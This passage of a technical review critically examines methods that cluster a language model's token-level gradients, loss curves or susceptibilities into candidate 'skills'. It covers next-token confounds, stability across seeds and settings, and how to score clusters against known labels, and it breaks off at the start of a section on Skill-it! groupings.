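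Low entropy does not make a cluster trivial, because some skills only ever produce one token. Michaud and colleagues allow for such skills in one version of their scaling calculation, which assumes that each quantum concerns a particular token. In that version, before the model learns the quantum, its loss on the token is what it would get from knowing only the token's frequency.

### How the next token enters a gradient

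As described earlier, the cosine between two gradients for one layer and one position is the cosine between the activations times the cosine between the error signals. This rule explains why gradients favour clusters with a shared next token. To derive it, take a linear layer that receives an activation a and has an error signal δ at its output. The gradient for the weight in row i and column j is δ<sub>i</sub>a<sub>j</sub>, so the gradient for the whole matrix is the outer product G = δaᵀ. For a second sample with gradient G′ = δ′a′ᵀ, multiplying the matching entries and adding them up gives

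Σ<sub>i,j</sub> δ<sub>i</sub>a<sub>j</sub>δ′<sub>i</sub>a′<sub>j</sub> = (δ · δ′)(a · a′).

Dividing both sides by the lengths of the gradients gives

cos(G, G′) = cos(δ, δ′) × cos(a, a′).

The activations depend only on the text so far, so the next token can only affect the gradient through the error signal. To see how, consider the end of the network and ignore the final layer norm. The model scores each token v by u<sub>v</sub> · h, where h is the last activation and u<sub>v</sub> is the token's unembedding vector, and then turns the scores into probabilities. If the right token is y and its probability is p, the error signal at h is

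δ = (1 − p)(r − u<sub>y</sub>),

where r is the average unembedding vector of the wrong tokens, weighted by their probabilities. Comparing directions removes the factor 1 − p, but every sample with the same next token still has −u<sub>y</sub> in its error signal.

Suppose the unembedding vectors all have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, and each sample has k equally likely wrong tokens. If two samples share the same right token but no wrong tokens, the cosine between their error signals is k/(k + 1), which is 0.5 with one wrong token and 0.9 with nine. If they share no tokens, the cosine is 0.

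The table shows what this can do to gradient similarity. The activation and error similarities are invented for illustration.

| Pair of samples | Activation similarity | Error similarity | Gradient similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same token, similar contexts | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| Same token, unlike contexts | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.27 |
| Same rule, different tokens | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| Unrelated | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.03 |

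Two commas in unlike contexts have a similarity of 0.27, three times the 0.09 for two samples where the model applies the same rule to different words. QDG converts these similarities to angles, which turns 0.27 into 0.59 and 0.09 into 0.53. The unrelated pair scores 0.51 after the same conversion, so a real shared rule could be hard to tell from noise.

The factorisation is exact for each weight matrix in the last MLP layer, where only the final position affects the prediction. In earlier layers, the same weights act at every position in the context, so the gradient is a sum of outer products. Comparing two samples then pairs every position in one text with every position in the other, and the resulting terms can reinforce or cancel one another. The cosine for the full gradient combines all the layers and gives more weight to those with larger gradients. The error signal also changes as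 it passes back through the network, which may weaken the next token's influence in the early layers. Bias weights, which a layer adds to its output, increase that influence because their gradient is the error signal alone.

Real unembedding vectors are not all at right angles to each other. If the vectors for numbers point in similar directions, samples that end in different numbers will have similar error signals. This could partly explain cluster 50, which contains numbered sequences and is QDG's best example of an abstract rule. A simple check would be to add samples that end in prices or years, which do not continue a sequence, and see whether they join the cluster.

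POLCA has the same bias, because it calculates projected losses from dot products with the gradient. Susceptibilities do not factor as cleanly, but they also use the loss on one token. If a change to the weights lowers the score for a line break in every context, it raises the loss on every sample that ends in a line break, whatever the reason for the break. Gordon and colleagues note that their clusters and QDG's would be formally related if the loss landscape were nondegenerate, meaning that the loss curves upwards in every direction around the trained weights.

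The choice of measurement also seems to matter, because the experiment with plain noise gave clusters with lower mean token entropy from the same model and texts. But those clusters were also smaller on average, so they had room for fewer different tokens.

The gradient formula cannot be the whole explanation, because surface clusters also appear without gradients. For example, Kangaslahti and colleagues found a cluster of continued nouns by clustering exact loss curves. POLCA produced a similar cluster.

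### Small models, easy samples and repeated templates

Small models, such as those used to produce the QDG and susceptibility clusters, may rely on surface rules. If a model predicts "States" because it has stored the pair "United States", a cluster containing only that phrase accurately describes what the model does.

Gordon and colleagues point to indirect evidence for this. Their clusters resemble the sparse autoencoder features that other researchers found in a one-layer transformer, which include many variants of "the" and "of". Features from a much larger model, Claude 3 Sonnet, are far more abstract, but those studies differed in more than model size.

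Within the Pythia family, larger models have not produced obviously more abstract clusters. When Gordon and colleagues repeated their analysis on models with up to 1.4 billion weights, they found fewer clusters, and most of the patterns had already appeared in Pythia-14M. They suggest that random walks may sample large models less well and that distances may be noisier with more components. The larger models may also respond to more modes, which could blur the groups. The result doesn't rule out abstract skills in those models, but it gives no sign that the method finds them.

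The choice of samples may also make clusters follow the surface of the text. QDG's confidence filter favours formulaic text. Gordon and colleagues describe no such filter, so it cannot explain their clusters, but their search may favour formulaic text later, when it rejects the main body of samples.

Repeated templates in the text clearly account for some of these clusters, including the many from DM Mathematics. At least nine others cover pieces of Enron email addresses, such as "HOU" after a slash and the company's name in three capitalisations. Two more cover the "D" and the "16" in the function name DSP16. The model has learned these patterns because they help it predict the text. The number of such clusters depends heavily on drawing as many samples from Enron's emails as from web pages, although the Pile contains far more web text.

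The labels can also make clusters seem more superficial than they are. The part-of-speech labels for POLCA's clusters could only describe local patterns. Claude's labels for the susceptibility clusters also tend to name a token and its neighbours. Two describe "in" and "and" as appearing in various contexts, and another is "Not clear". The examples in each of these clusters may have only the token in common, or they may share a pattern too distant to notice in a short extract.

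### Do the clusters separate and join tokens by role?

The main argument against the view that the clusters only follow the surface of the text is that the susceptibility clusters separate some tokens by role, such as the asterisks, and group others together, such as the variables. Gordon and colleagues conclude from such examples that the clusters reflect internal structure.

Separation is weaker evidence than it seems, because the method also splits tokens where no difference in role is visible. It produced four clusters of "and", labeled "after commas and list items", "after comma in scientific/technical lists", "after list items in scientific/technical text" and "in scientific/technical text". If these four have different roles, the labels do not show how. One published example of separation also appears to be a mistake. A table in the paper describes a cluster as the slash used as a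 division sign, but the full list describes the same cluster as the digits that follow the slash.

Different tokens can also share a cluster simply because the words are similar. *N-Grammer* (2022) describes a transformer with an added layer that assigns tokens to clusters. The researchers passed 32,000 individual token embeddings through the layer, with no surrounding text. The clusters they chose to publish include one for sports and games, one for places, one for animals and fruits, and two for the arts. The embeddings alone were therefore enough to produce themed groups. Months and seasons, or "thus", "therefore" and "hence", could share a cluster for the same reason.

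A more convincing example is a cluster of words that follow "the" in mathematics problems, including "second", "third", "smallest", "biggest" and "remainder". Similarity of meaning explains this group poorly, because "remainder" has little in common with "second" except that both can fill the same place in a question. The surrounding text might still explain it, because all the samples follow the same word and come from a narrow set of question templates.

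Gordon and colleagues also list 18 clusters that they consider higher-level because the clusters group different tokens by function or depend on structure over longer distances. They acknowledge that even these are "still quite low-level". Many depend only on a word class and one neighbour, such as digits after a minus sign, superlatives after "the", or "However" and "Therefore" at the start of a sentence. One covers the double space between multiple-choice options.

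The contents of HTML closing tags are a better candidate, because they depend on the opening tag. But most closing tags in the published sample end a link, so a model could do well by always guessing "a". QDG's TinyStories cluster of nouns mentioned earlier in the story is harder to explain by nearby words.

### Controls that could separate the explanations

The simplest control is to group the samples by their next token and compare these groups with the clusters. If the two groupings are nearly the same, the method has added little. Grouping by both the next token and the last few tokens of context would test for fixed phrases. A third control is to cluster text embeddings of the same samples into the same number of clusters. Neither Michaud and colleagues nor Gordon and colleagues report any of these comparisons.

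*Skill-it!* includes a text-embedding control, though for a different signature and on the synthetic LEGO data. Clustering with Sentence-BERT, which represents a sentence's meaning as a vector, recovered the built-in skills with 23.9% accuracy, compared with 61.0% for losses over several training runs. The losses therefore contained information about the skills that the embeddings lacked. But LEGO consists of artificial strings in one format, so a sentence embedding can capture few differences between them. A text embedding would probably do much better on ordinary text, where multiplication signs appear among numbers and closing tags appear in HTML.

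For whole documents, Sridharan and colleagues' experts did better with gradient clusters than with text clusters. This does not establish whether clusters of single tokens reflect more than the surface of the text.

An untrained model would be another useful control for QDG. Its unembedding vectors are random, but samples with the same next token still share the same vector, so the factorisation applies as it does after training. Clusters that appear in both the trained and untrained models cannot be evidence of a learned skill.

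A stricter approach is to hold the next token fixed and cluster only the samples that end in it. This removes most of the similarity that gradients have because they share a next token, so the remaining differences come mainly from the context. Researchers could then measure how much more the clusters reveal about the token's role than the preceding token does.

For example, suppose that 100 asterisks are multiplication signs and 100 mark emphasis. Without further information, the uncertainty about an asterisk's role is 1 bit. If a number or variable comes directly before 95 of the multiplication signs and none of the emphasis marks, checking for one reduces the average uncertainty to 0.145 bits. Clusters that separated the two roles perfectly would add only those remaining 0.145 bits of information.

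The best samples for such a test would have the same next token and the same nearby words but differ in something further away. With line breaks, for example, researchers could take a passage of wrapped text and change only the start of a line, so that the same last ten words end a full line in one version and a half-empty line in the other. If the model tracks line length, it should predict a line break much more confidently after the full line. A cluster for line length should include the breaks after full lines and exclude those after half-empty lines.

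## How many clusters there are and how stable they are

Michaud and colleagues sorted Pythia tokens into 400 clusters because they set the algorithm to find 400. Gordon and colleagues set no target and got 510, but the total still depended on settings such as the minimum cluster size of 20. Neither number is a reliable count of the model's skills unless the clusters stay much the same when researchers change details that shouldn't matter. If a cluster of line breaks passed every control for surface text but disappeared when the algorithm started from another random seed, it would be poor evidence that the model has a skill for tracking line length.

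### What can vary

| What varies | How to test it | What unstable clusters might mean |
|---|---|---|
| Sample of text | Cluster another set of tokens that partly overlaps with the original set | The sample is too small |
| Algorithm's random seed | Cluster the same signatures again | Several groupings fit about equally well |
| Settings | Change the number of clusters or neighbours | The researchers' choices determine the boundaries |
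| Training seed | Train the same kind of model again | The two runs learned different things |
| Checkpoint | Use an earlier or later copy of the model | The model was still learning |
| Model size | Use a larger or smaller model | Models of different sizes work differently |

Clustering the same model with new text, another algorithm seed or slightly different settings should give similar clusters, apart from their granularity, because the model has not changed. Differences in clusters between training runs, checkpoints and model sizes may reflect real differences between the models. For instance, some of the small Pythia models that Baherwani and colleagues studied never learned to repeat a sequence, so they should have no cluster for that skill.

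Stability alone is weak evidence that clusters reflect a model's skills. A program that grouped tokens only by the next token would return the same groups for every training seed and model size, without measuring anything in the model.

### Comparing two groupings

The *adjusted Rand index* compares two groupings of the same tokens by counting pairs. Let A be the number of pairs that one grouping puts together, B the number that the other puts together, S the number that both put together, and N the number of all possible pairs. If the groups kept their sizes but had random members, S would average AB/N. The index is

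(S − AB/N) / (½(A + B) − AB/N).

It is 1 for identical groupings and averages 0 for random ones.

Suppose one run of an algorithm divides six tokens into abc / def, and another divides them into abc / de / f. The first run puts A = 6 pairs of tokens in the same group, and the second puts B = 4. Of the N = 15 possible pairs, S = 4 share a group in both runs. AB/N is 1.6 and the mean of A and B is 5, so the adjusted Rand index is (4 − 1.6) / (5 − 1.6) = 0.71.

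The two runs do not conflict, despite what looks like a fair amount of disagreement, because the finer one only separates f from d and e. Splitting larger groups can lower the index severely. For example, splitting each of 400 clusters of 100 tokens into four equal parts gives an index of only 0.39, even though no token has moved to an unrelated cluster.

Nesting therefore needs its own measure. A simple one is S/B, the share of the finer grouping's pairs that the coarser grouping also keeps together. The table gives both measures for three alternatives to abc / def.

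| Alternative grouping | Adjusted Rand index | Share of its pairs also together in abc / def |
|---|---|---|
| abc / de / f | 0.71 | 1 |
| abcd / ef | 0.32 | 0.57 |
| ab / c / d / e / f | 0.19 | 1 |

The last grouping has the lowest index, although each of its clusters lies within either abc or def. The grouping abcd / ef scores higher, even though it separates d from e and f. The nesting share would average A/N for random groupings, or 0.40 here, so researchers should report this average alongside the nesting share.

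Both measures require every token to belong to a group. HDBSCAN and the susceptibility search leave many tokens out, so researchers have to either drop those tokens from the comparison or treat each as its own group. This choice could change the score considerably when more than a third of the samples are unclustered, as in Pythia-14M.

A high stability score can also come from the wrong number of clusters. If three equally large groups of tokens are at positions 0, 1 and 5 on a line, k-means with two clusters will merge the groups at 0 and 1 every time, so the result is perfectly stable but misses a group. If the groups were at 0, 5 and 10, merging the middle one with either neighbour would fit equally well, so small differences in the sample would decide the result. Stability suggests that one solution fits clearly better than others with the same number of clusters, but that number may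 still be wrong.

### The sizes of QDG's clusters

Michaud and colleagues tested a prediction about the sizes of QDG's clusters, but did not report how well the clusters agree from run to run. In their theory, the k-th most common quantum helps on a share of samples proportional to k<sup>−(α+1)</sup>. If each cluster collects the samples of one quantum, a plot of cluster size against rank on logarithmic axes should be a straight line with a slope of −(α+1). They had measured an α of 0.083 from the losses of the Pythia models, which implies a slope of about −1.08.

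The researchers could not tell in advance how many clusters to use, so they ran QDG with many different numbers and plotted cluster size against rank for each. Because some of the curves did not look like clean power laws, they measured the slope of the envelope, the line along the outer edge of all the curves, and found it was about −1.24 between the 100th and the 1,000th largest clusters. Over that range, cluster sizes would shrink about 12-fold with the predicted slope and 17-fold with the measured one.

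Different parts of the envelope can come from different runs. For example, a run with 400 clusters contributes nothing beyond rank 400. The envelope's slope therefore describes the runs collectively and may not match the slope of any single run.

To test how accurate the slope is, Michaud and colleagues ran QDG on the parity data, where they had set the subtask frequencies themselves. The true slope was −1.4, but QDG gave about −1.1. This may be partly because most subtasks are so rare. With these frequencies, a sample of 10,000 contains on average fewer than six examples of the 100th most common subtask and less than one of the 500th, so spectral clustering has very few examples from which to identify the rarer subtasks.

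Their toy model of noisy gradients, mentioned earlier, had 1,000 subtasks. The size of subtask i was 1,000/i<sup>α</sup> rounded down, where α here is the slope without its minus sign. They tried three levels of noise and gradients with 30, 100 or 1,000 dimensions. The version with the most noise and the most dimensions came closest to the Pythia curves, including a sag in the middle and a sharp drop at the end. They then varied the true slope from −0.8 to −1.5, and the slope of the envelope followed it with an error of around 0.2.

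Michaud and colleagues conclude that the uncertainty is at least 0.2, so a gap of 0.16 is within the margin of error. That is correct, but the margin is very wide for testing the prediction. The theory's α is the steepness of the slope minus 1, so a slope of −1.24 ± 0.2 allows any α from 0.04 to 0.44. That range includes the predicted 0.083, but also values five times as large. The parity test also gives reason to suspect a bias. If QDG made the Pythia slope too shallow by the same 0.3, the true slope would be about −1.5, well away from the predicted −1.083.

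The slope also has a simpler possible explanation. Word frequencies in ordinary text roughly follow Zipf's law, which gives a slope near −1. Most QDG clusters consist of samples with the same next token, so their sizes may partly reflect how common those tokens are. The confidence filter changes these frequencies, but researchers could still check by ranking the next tokens of the same 10,000 samples by frequency. Nobody has published that comparison. A slope near −1 therefore does little to support the theory, although a slope of −2 would have counted against it.

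### Fewer clusters in larger models

Gordon and colleagues found fewer clusters when they repeated their susceptibility analysis on the same text with five larger Pythia models. If larger models learn more quanta, a method that finds quanta should find more clusters in them.

| Weights in the model | Clusters found | Compared with the smallest model | Components measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 510 | 100% | 32 |
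| 31 million | 358 | 70% | 56 |
| 70 million | 254 | 50% | 56 |
| 160 million | 311 | 61% | 158 |
| 410 million | 241 | 47% | 410 |
| 1.4 billion | 249 | 49% | 410 |

As mentioned earlier, they suggest poorer sampling, noisier distances and responses to more modes as possible reasons.

Longer signatures could make distances noisier. Suppose, for example, that two groups of samples differ by 4 units in one component, and every component has independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. With 32 components, the average squared distance is 64 between members of the same group and 80 between members of different groups, a gap of 25%. With 410 components, the figures are 820 and 836, a gap of 2%. A sample's neighbours would then come almost equally from both groups. Real signatures are less extreme, since many of the added components probably carry useful information.

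The sampling settings also differed. Gordon and colleagues set nβ, which controls how strongly the loss steers the random walk, to 3 for the four smaller models and 10 for the two largest. The number of steps between recorded weight settings ranged from 55 to 200. In Pythia-14M, setting nβ to zero cut the number of clusters from 510 to 288, a drop about as large as those in the table. The counts therefore reflect the method's sensitivity as much as anything in the models, and are not evidence that larger models have fewer skills.

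The researchers also tested whether the 510 original clusters remain clusters in the larger models. For each larger model, they built a graph of the same 780,000 samples from that model's susceptibilities and calculated the conductance of each original cluster on it. They report values well below 1 in every model, compared with about 1 for random sets of samples. They conclude that the clusters reflect patterns in the text that larger models also learn to respond to.

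This is the best stability result for any of the clustering methods, because the comparison uses the clusters' actual members and covers a hundredfold range of model sizes. But random sets are a weak baseline, because a set the size of an average cluster contains only about one sample in 800, so nearly all of its links lead outside. Any group of samples that share a next token would probably do better, even if it mixed several roles. A fairer comparison would use random groups with the same next token and the same source of text. A conductance below 1 also does not mean that the search would find the same cluster in the larger model, because a different group might have a lower conductance.

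### Changing POLCA's directions

Kangaslahti and colleagues tested how much their results depend on the directions along which POLCA splits the loss. They compared the original directions with random ones and with directions computed from the same checkpoints in shuffled order. The order can matter because each new direction must be at right angles to all the earlier ones.

The scores given earlier were for the single best cluster. For each set of directions, the table gives averages over the three clusters with the highest carry homogeneity. F1 combines homogeneity and recall.

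| Directions | Homogeneity | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.94 | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| Shuffled order | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| Random | 0.87 | 0.59 | 0.70 |

Changing only the order lowered homogeneity by 0.09, slightly below that of random directions, but barely changed recall. Kangaslahti and colleagues describe the alternatives as only slightly worse. Their tables give one result for each kind of direction, so it is unclear how much the results would vary with another random set or another shuffle.

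These tests measure whether some cluster still matches a known skill, which is a weaker requirement than stability. Two sets of directions could each produce a good cluster of carries even if all their other clusters differed. For English text, where nobody knows the right groups, the researchers did not report testing other directions.

### Dictionaries that depend on the seed

Researchers have run much more thorough tests of this kind on sparse autoencoders. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two autoencoders with 32,768 features each on the same layer of Pythia-160M, using the same text in the same order. Only the random seed for the initial weights differed.

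Features have no natural order, so Paulo and Belrose matched them with the Hungarian algorithm, which pairs every feature in one autoencoder with a different feature in the other in the way that maximizes the average cosine similarity. They matched the encoder vectors, which detect a feature, separately from the decoder vectors, which write it back into the activation. They counted a feature as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, and only 42% of the features met this standard. When they compared one autoencoder with eight others, about 35% of its features had no counterpart in any of them.

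For Llama 3 8B, autoencoders with 131,000 features shared 30% of them between seeds. Larger dictionaries overlapped less, while longer training increased the overlap. Earlier studies had found more than 90% of features shared between seeds in GPT-2, but they used smaller dictionaries and a different activation function. Paulo and Belrose also found more overlap with that activation function.

Shared features were easier to explain on average, but some unmatched features also had clear meanings, such as abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. A single training run can therefore miss easily interpreted features that another run finds.

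In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) estimated the probability that each feature would reappear in similar form in an independently trained autoencoder. Stable features carried most of the information needed to rebuild the activations and preserve the model's predictions. Unstable features had little effect individually, and most responded to rare surface patterns. But groups of unstable features covered directions that recurred across seeds. In a synthetic test, autoencoders recovered the right subspace but divided it into different features each time.

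Two autoencoders can learn features that span the same space but share none of them by Paulo and Belrose's test. Suppose one autoencoder learns the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another learns (2, 2, −1)/3, (2, −1, 2)/3 and (−1, 2, 2)/3. Both sets span the same three-dimensional space, but the highest cosine between any two directions from different autoencoders is 0.67, which is too low for any of the features to count as shared.

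Gradient Atoms also learns a dictionary, so its atoms could vary between runs in the same way. If they do, researchers should compare the subspaces that groups of atoms span before concluding that the method has found nothing reproducible.

### Whether there is a right number

The distances between samples may not determine a single correct grouping. In *An Impossibility Theorem for Clustering* (2002), the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg considered three conditions that a clustering method might reasonably meet:

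- *Scale invariance*: multiplying every distance by the same number leaves the groups unchanged.
- *Richness*: for every possible grouping, some set of distances produces it.
- *Consistency*: shrinking distances within groups and stretching distances between them leaves the groups unchanged.

He proved that no method can meet all three. Richness means that some set of distances puts every sample in its own group. Every pair is then in different groups, so consistency means that any larger distances give the same result. Multiplying any other set of distances by a big enough number makes them larger than the first set, and scale invariance means that this multiplication doesn't change the result. The method would therefore put every sample in its own group whatever the data, which contradicts richness.

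K-means and spectral clustering with a fixed number of clusters violate richness because they cannot return any other number. A method that joins all samples closer than a fixed distance violates scale invariance. Consistency is the easiest condition to drop deliberately. Suppose a cluster contains line breaks from court opinions and from code, and the distances shrink much more within each source than between them. It would be sensible to split the cluster into the two tight subgroups that result, but under consistency it must stay whole. The theorem therefore still allows many useful methods. It applies to methods that return one flat grouping, and a tree of nested groupings removes the need to choose a single level.

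Skills may form such a tree. A flat clustering method would then cut the tree at a height that depends on the method's settings, so 100, 400 and 1,600 clusters could all be accurate. Several results fit this idea. Dalvi and colleagues' annotators judged most of the merged pairs of BERT clusters to be sensible larger groups. Paulo and Belrose describe earlier findings that several specific features in a large autoencoder replace one feature from a small one, and that a second autoencoder trained on the features breaks them into more specific parts. They conclude that researchers should look for useful ways to divide activations into categories, which can themselves be divided further.

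The alternative is that no level is privileged and the groups depend largely on the method. The seed results fit this reading better. If features formed a tree, two dictionaries of the same size should cut it at about the same height and find mostly the same features, but most features in the Pythia-160M and Llama autoencoders had no match across seeds. A tree could explain this only if different runs cut different branches to different depths. Splitting can also leave gaps in a general feature. In one case that Paulo and Belrose cite, a feature for words beginning with L can fail to respond to "lion" because a specific feature for that token responds instead.

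Two clusterings can also disagree because they group samples by different real properties. For example, a set of 400 line breaks could come half from court opinions and half from code, with half of each ending a full line and half ending a paragraph. One run might group them by source and another by whether they end a line or a paragraph. Both groupings would be meaningful, but their adjusted Rand index would be about 0, and neither would nest inside the other. Polygenic samples make such disagreement likely because each one belongs with several different sets of samples.

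Michaud and colleagues suggest another kind of hierarchy, in which a model has to learn some quanta before others. For example, carrying a digit might depend on adding single digits, even though it isn't a type of single-digit addition. A tree of clusters would not show such dependencies, but the order in which skills appear during training might.

The autoencoder results so far suggest that broad structure recurs across runs, while finer divisions depend on the run. Whether the same holds for clusters of gradients or susceptibilities is unknown. One test would be to run QDG separately with 100, 400 and 1,600 clusters and measure how well the finer groups nest in the coarser ones. Ward's method and repeated splitting can't test this because they produce nested groups from any data.

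### Tests that are still missing

| Method | What researchers have varied | Main tests not yet reported |
|---|---|---|
| QDG | Number of clusters, comparing only sizes | Text sample, algorithm seed, training seed, checkpoint, larger Pythia models |
| Gradient Atoms | Penalty strength, comparing documents per atom | Other documents, dictionary seed, training seed, other models |
| POLCA | Directions, comparing carries and breakthroughs | Text sample, clustering settings, training seed, checkpoint spacing, model size |
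| Susceptibility clusters | Model size and strength of the loss term | Text sample, search seed, number of neighbours, training seed, checkpoint |
| Activation clusters | Text, algorithm, number of clusters and model, comparing mainly matches with labels | Agreement between the members of clusters, training seed |

Gordon and colleagues say that reasonable changes in settings did not affect their results much, but they do not publish the comparison. Wang, Baker and colleagues came closer to a full set of tests in earlier work on the 3-million-weight model. They repeated their principal component analysis on ten separate samples of text, reported how much the results varied, and compared four training seeds and several checkpoints. However, they compared principal components and plots, and had no clusters whose members they could check.

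Some of the missing tests would take very little computation. Repeating QDG with a new algorithm seed would reuse the similarity matrix, which is the slow part to compute. The same is true of the susceptibility search, which picks its starting points at random and might return different clusters in a different order. Testing the training seed would take more work, since each copy of Pythia-14M could need up to another 1,920 processor-hours, but the models already exist. Baherwani and colleagues studied ten training runs of that size.

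## How often clusters match skills that people have named

Even perfectly stable clusters could have little in common with the skills that people have named. Checking for a match means measuring both the share of clusters that fit a description a person would recognise and the share of skills on some list that have a cluster. Most studies measure only the share of clusters.

Most of a method's clusters can fit a description even when few of the named skills have a cluster, and the reverse can also happen. Suppose researchers list 20 skills, from closing brackets to carrying digits, and a method returns 100 clusters. A reader finds a clear theme in 90 of them, but all 90 concern either line breaks or common word pairs, two of the 20 skills. Then 90% of the clusters fit a description, but only 10% of the skills have a cluster. If a method instead returned one good cluster for each skill and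 480 clusters of noise, 4% of its clusters would fit a description and 100% of the skills would have a cluster.

In practice, one share can change without the other. When Hawasly and colleagues switched from Ward's method to k-means on the same BERT tokens, the share of clusters that matched a part of speech rose by about 12 percentage points, but the share of parts of speech with a matching cluster did not change.

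The second share depends on the list, and nobody has a complete list of a model's skills. Researchers should at least finalize the list before they look at the clusters, or they will tend to include the skills they have already found.

### Homogeneity, completeness and chance

*Homogeneity* is how far the members of a cluster share one known label. *Completeness* is how far the samples with one label fall in the same cluster. Kangaslahti and colleagues measured a single cluster's homogeneity as the share of its tokens that have the label, and used recall in place of completeness.

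For a whole grouping, the usual versions are based on entropy. Let H(label) be the uncertainty about a sample's label, and H(label | cluster) the average uncertainty that remains once we know its cluster. Then

homogeneity = 1 − H(label | cluster) / H(label),

completeness = 1 − H(cluster | label) / H(cluster).

The table applies both to eight tokens, four with a carry (C) and four without (N).

| Grouping | Homogeneity | Completeness |
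|---|---|---|
| CCCCNNNN | 0 | 1 |
| CCCC / NNNN | 1 | 1 |
| CCCN / CNNN | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| CC / CC / NN / NN | 1 | 0.50 |
| Eight clusters of one token | 1 | 0.33 |

In the third grouping, each cluster is 75% pure but homogeneity is only 0.19, so researchers need to state which measure they use. Splitting clusters can never lower homogeneity, so eight clusters of one token each get a perfect score even though they are useless.

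Low completeness is not always a fault. Gradient Atoms split grammar correction and code into several atoms each, and Rosser suggests that the separate atoms may reflect different levels of sentence complexity or different families of programming languages. If the model handles these separately, "code" is too broad a name for any one of its skills.

Scores also need a correction for chance. If random clusters of the same sizes would score E on average, the corrected score is (score − E) / (1 − E), which is 0 for a chance result and 1 for a perfect one. The adjusted Rand index has the same form. In three-digit addition, about 47% of the tens and hundreds digits receive a carry. With that as E, the best carry homogeneity for exact loss falls from 0.514 to 0.08, while POLCA's falls only from 0.973 to 0.95. But POLCA drops many tokens before clustering, so its E should be the share of carries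 among the remaining tokens, which could be higher.

### The best of many clusters

Reporting only the best cluster can make a useless method look perfect. Suppose half of all tokens have a carry and a program puts tokens into clusters of five at random. All five tokens in a cluster will have a carry with probability (1/2)⁵, or 1 in 32, so about 3 of every 100 clusters will be pure. With 100 such clusters, the chance that at least one is pure is 96%, so the highest homogeneity would almost always be 1.

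Larger clusters are much less likely to match a skill by chance. Kangaslahti and colleagues set a minimum of 150 tokens per cluster in the addition experiment. For a random cluster of that size, the share of carries has a standard error of about 4 percentage points, so the carry cluster's 97.3% is more than 11 standard errors above one half. Sampling luck can't explain that score, although the researchers' tuning on the same labels may have raised it.

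A simple safeguard is to shuffle the labels many times and record the best cluster's score each time. The best score with the real labels should be well above the scores with shuffled labels.

### What each method has matched

The studies differ widely in how much of a cluster must fit a label for the cluster to count as a match. Kangaslahti and colleagues required 70% of a cluster to fit a part-of-speech label, while Dalvi and colleagues and Sajjad and colleagues required 90% of a cluster's words to share a category. *On the Transformation of Latent Space in Fine-Tuned NLP Models* (2022) sets the threshold at 95% and counts only clusters with more than five distinct words. The paper reports that its patterns held at other thresholds too. This supports comparisons between layers or models, but the percentage of clusters that match still depends on the threshold.

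| What researchers clustered | Labels | Who or what judged | Share matched | What they left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token gradients (QDG) | Added afterwards | The researchers | "Many" of 400 clusters, with no count | Tokens with a loss above 0.1 nats, and repeats of three tokens |
| Document gradients (Gradient Atoms) | Added afterwards | A coherence score and Rosser's descriptions | No count, but 43 of 500 atoms had a coherence above 0.1 | Descriptions of 450 atoms |
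| Document gradients, two teacher models | Known | Comparison with labels | F1 of 98.7% | None reported |
| Loss curves, LEGO | Known | Comparison with labels | 61.0% of samples | None |
| POLCA, addition | Known | Comparison with labels | 97.3% of the best cluster | On average 2,361 of 5,000 tokens per direction, plus outliers |
| POLCA, Wikipedia | Added afterwards | A tagging program, then the researchers | A simple label in 22 of 26 directions | 4 directions, on average 6,656 of 12,600 tokens per direction, and outliers |
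| Susceptibilities, Pythia-14M | Added afterwards | Claude Opus 4.5, then the researchers | Over 90% of sampled members on theme in 7 of 12 clusters | Up to 64% of samples were in a cluster, so at least 36% were not |
| BERT activations | Added afterwards | Three annotators | 87.1% of 279 clusters | Function words, and words that were very rare or common |
| BERT activations | Known parts of speech | Comparison with labels from a classifier | 30% of 1,000 clusters | As above |

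The shares are percentages of different things (clusters, directions, samples or the members of one cluster), so they can't be used to rank the methods. The two BERT rows describe clusters from the same layer. Much of the gap between 87.1% and 30% arises because the annotators accepted any relation they could see, while the automatic comparison accepted only one kind.

The highest scores against known labels come from tests with very few categories, such as two teachers or whether there is a carry. None of the rows for ordinary text gives the share of named skills that have a cluster. Omissions also matter, because a method that sets aside half of the tokens may have excluded the ones that no label would fit.

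### Recovering five known skills

The LEGO experiment in *Skill-it!* comes closest to testing both questions at once, because the researchers knew every skill in the data and k-means had to assign every sample to a cluster. Each LEGO problem is a chain of five variables with values of 0 or 1. For example, a problem might give the clauses a = 1, b = not a, c = b, d = not c and e = d in scrambled order. The model has to give the value of one variable. *Skill-it!* treats each position in the chain as a separate skill, so finding d, which is 1 here, is the fourth skill.

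One experiment used k-means to sort 500 LEGO problems, 100 for each of five skills, into five groups. The loss-based version represented each problem by 1,200 losses from ten training runs. Clustering on these losses recovered the skills with 61.0% accuracy, compared with 38.4% for a trained model's internal vectors. The three other representations, none of which came from a model trained on LEGO, scored between 23.9% and 25.2%.

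If the researchers paired clusters with skills in whichever way gave the highest accuracy, as is usual, random groups of this size would score about 24%, rather than the 20% expected from five equally common skills. The three weakest signatures would then have done no better than chance. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect grouping, the trained model's vector scores about 0.19 and the losses, the best signature, score about 0.49. The clustering was also given the correct number of clusters, which nobody knows for ordinary text.

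The models may not have learned some of the skills. In a related experiment with a fixed, unbalanced mixture, the models mastered the first skill in 6,000 steps but had an average loss of 0.67 to 0.69 on the other four, close to the loss from guessing between 0 and 1 (ln 2, or 0.69). If this also happened in some of the ten clustering runs, those runs provided little information to tell the unlearned skills apart. A model that guesses may also lean towards one answer, which lowers the loss on every problem with that answer. K-means could then have grouped some problems by their answers instead of their position in the chain. Comparing the clusters with the answers would test this.

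The five positions may also not be five separate skills for the model. The researchers found that training on the second and fourth skills together helped with the fourth, but training on the third and fourth together did not, even though the third variable comes directly before the fourth in the chain. They conclude that intuitions about how skills depend on each other do not always match how the model learns them. A method could therefore score below 100% because it finds the model's own divisions, even on data that people built from known parts.

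### Human groupings that do not behave like skills

*Skill-it!* also tested whether familiar ways of sorting text behave like skills. It trained a model briefly on one group of examples, measured the model's loss on every other group, and drew an arrow from the first group to each group whose loss fell.

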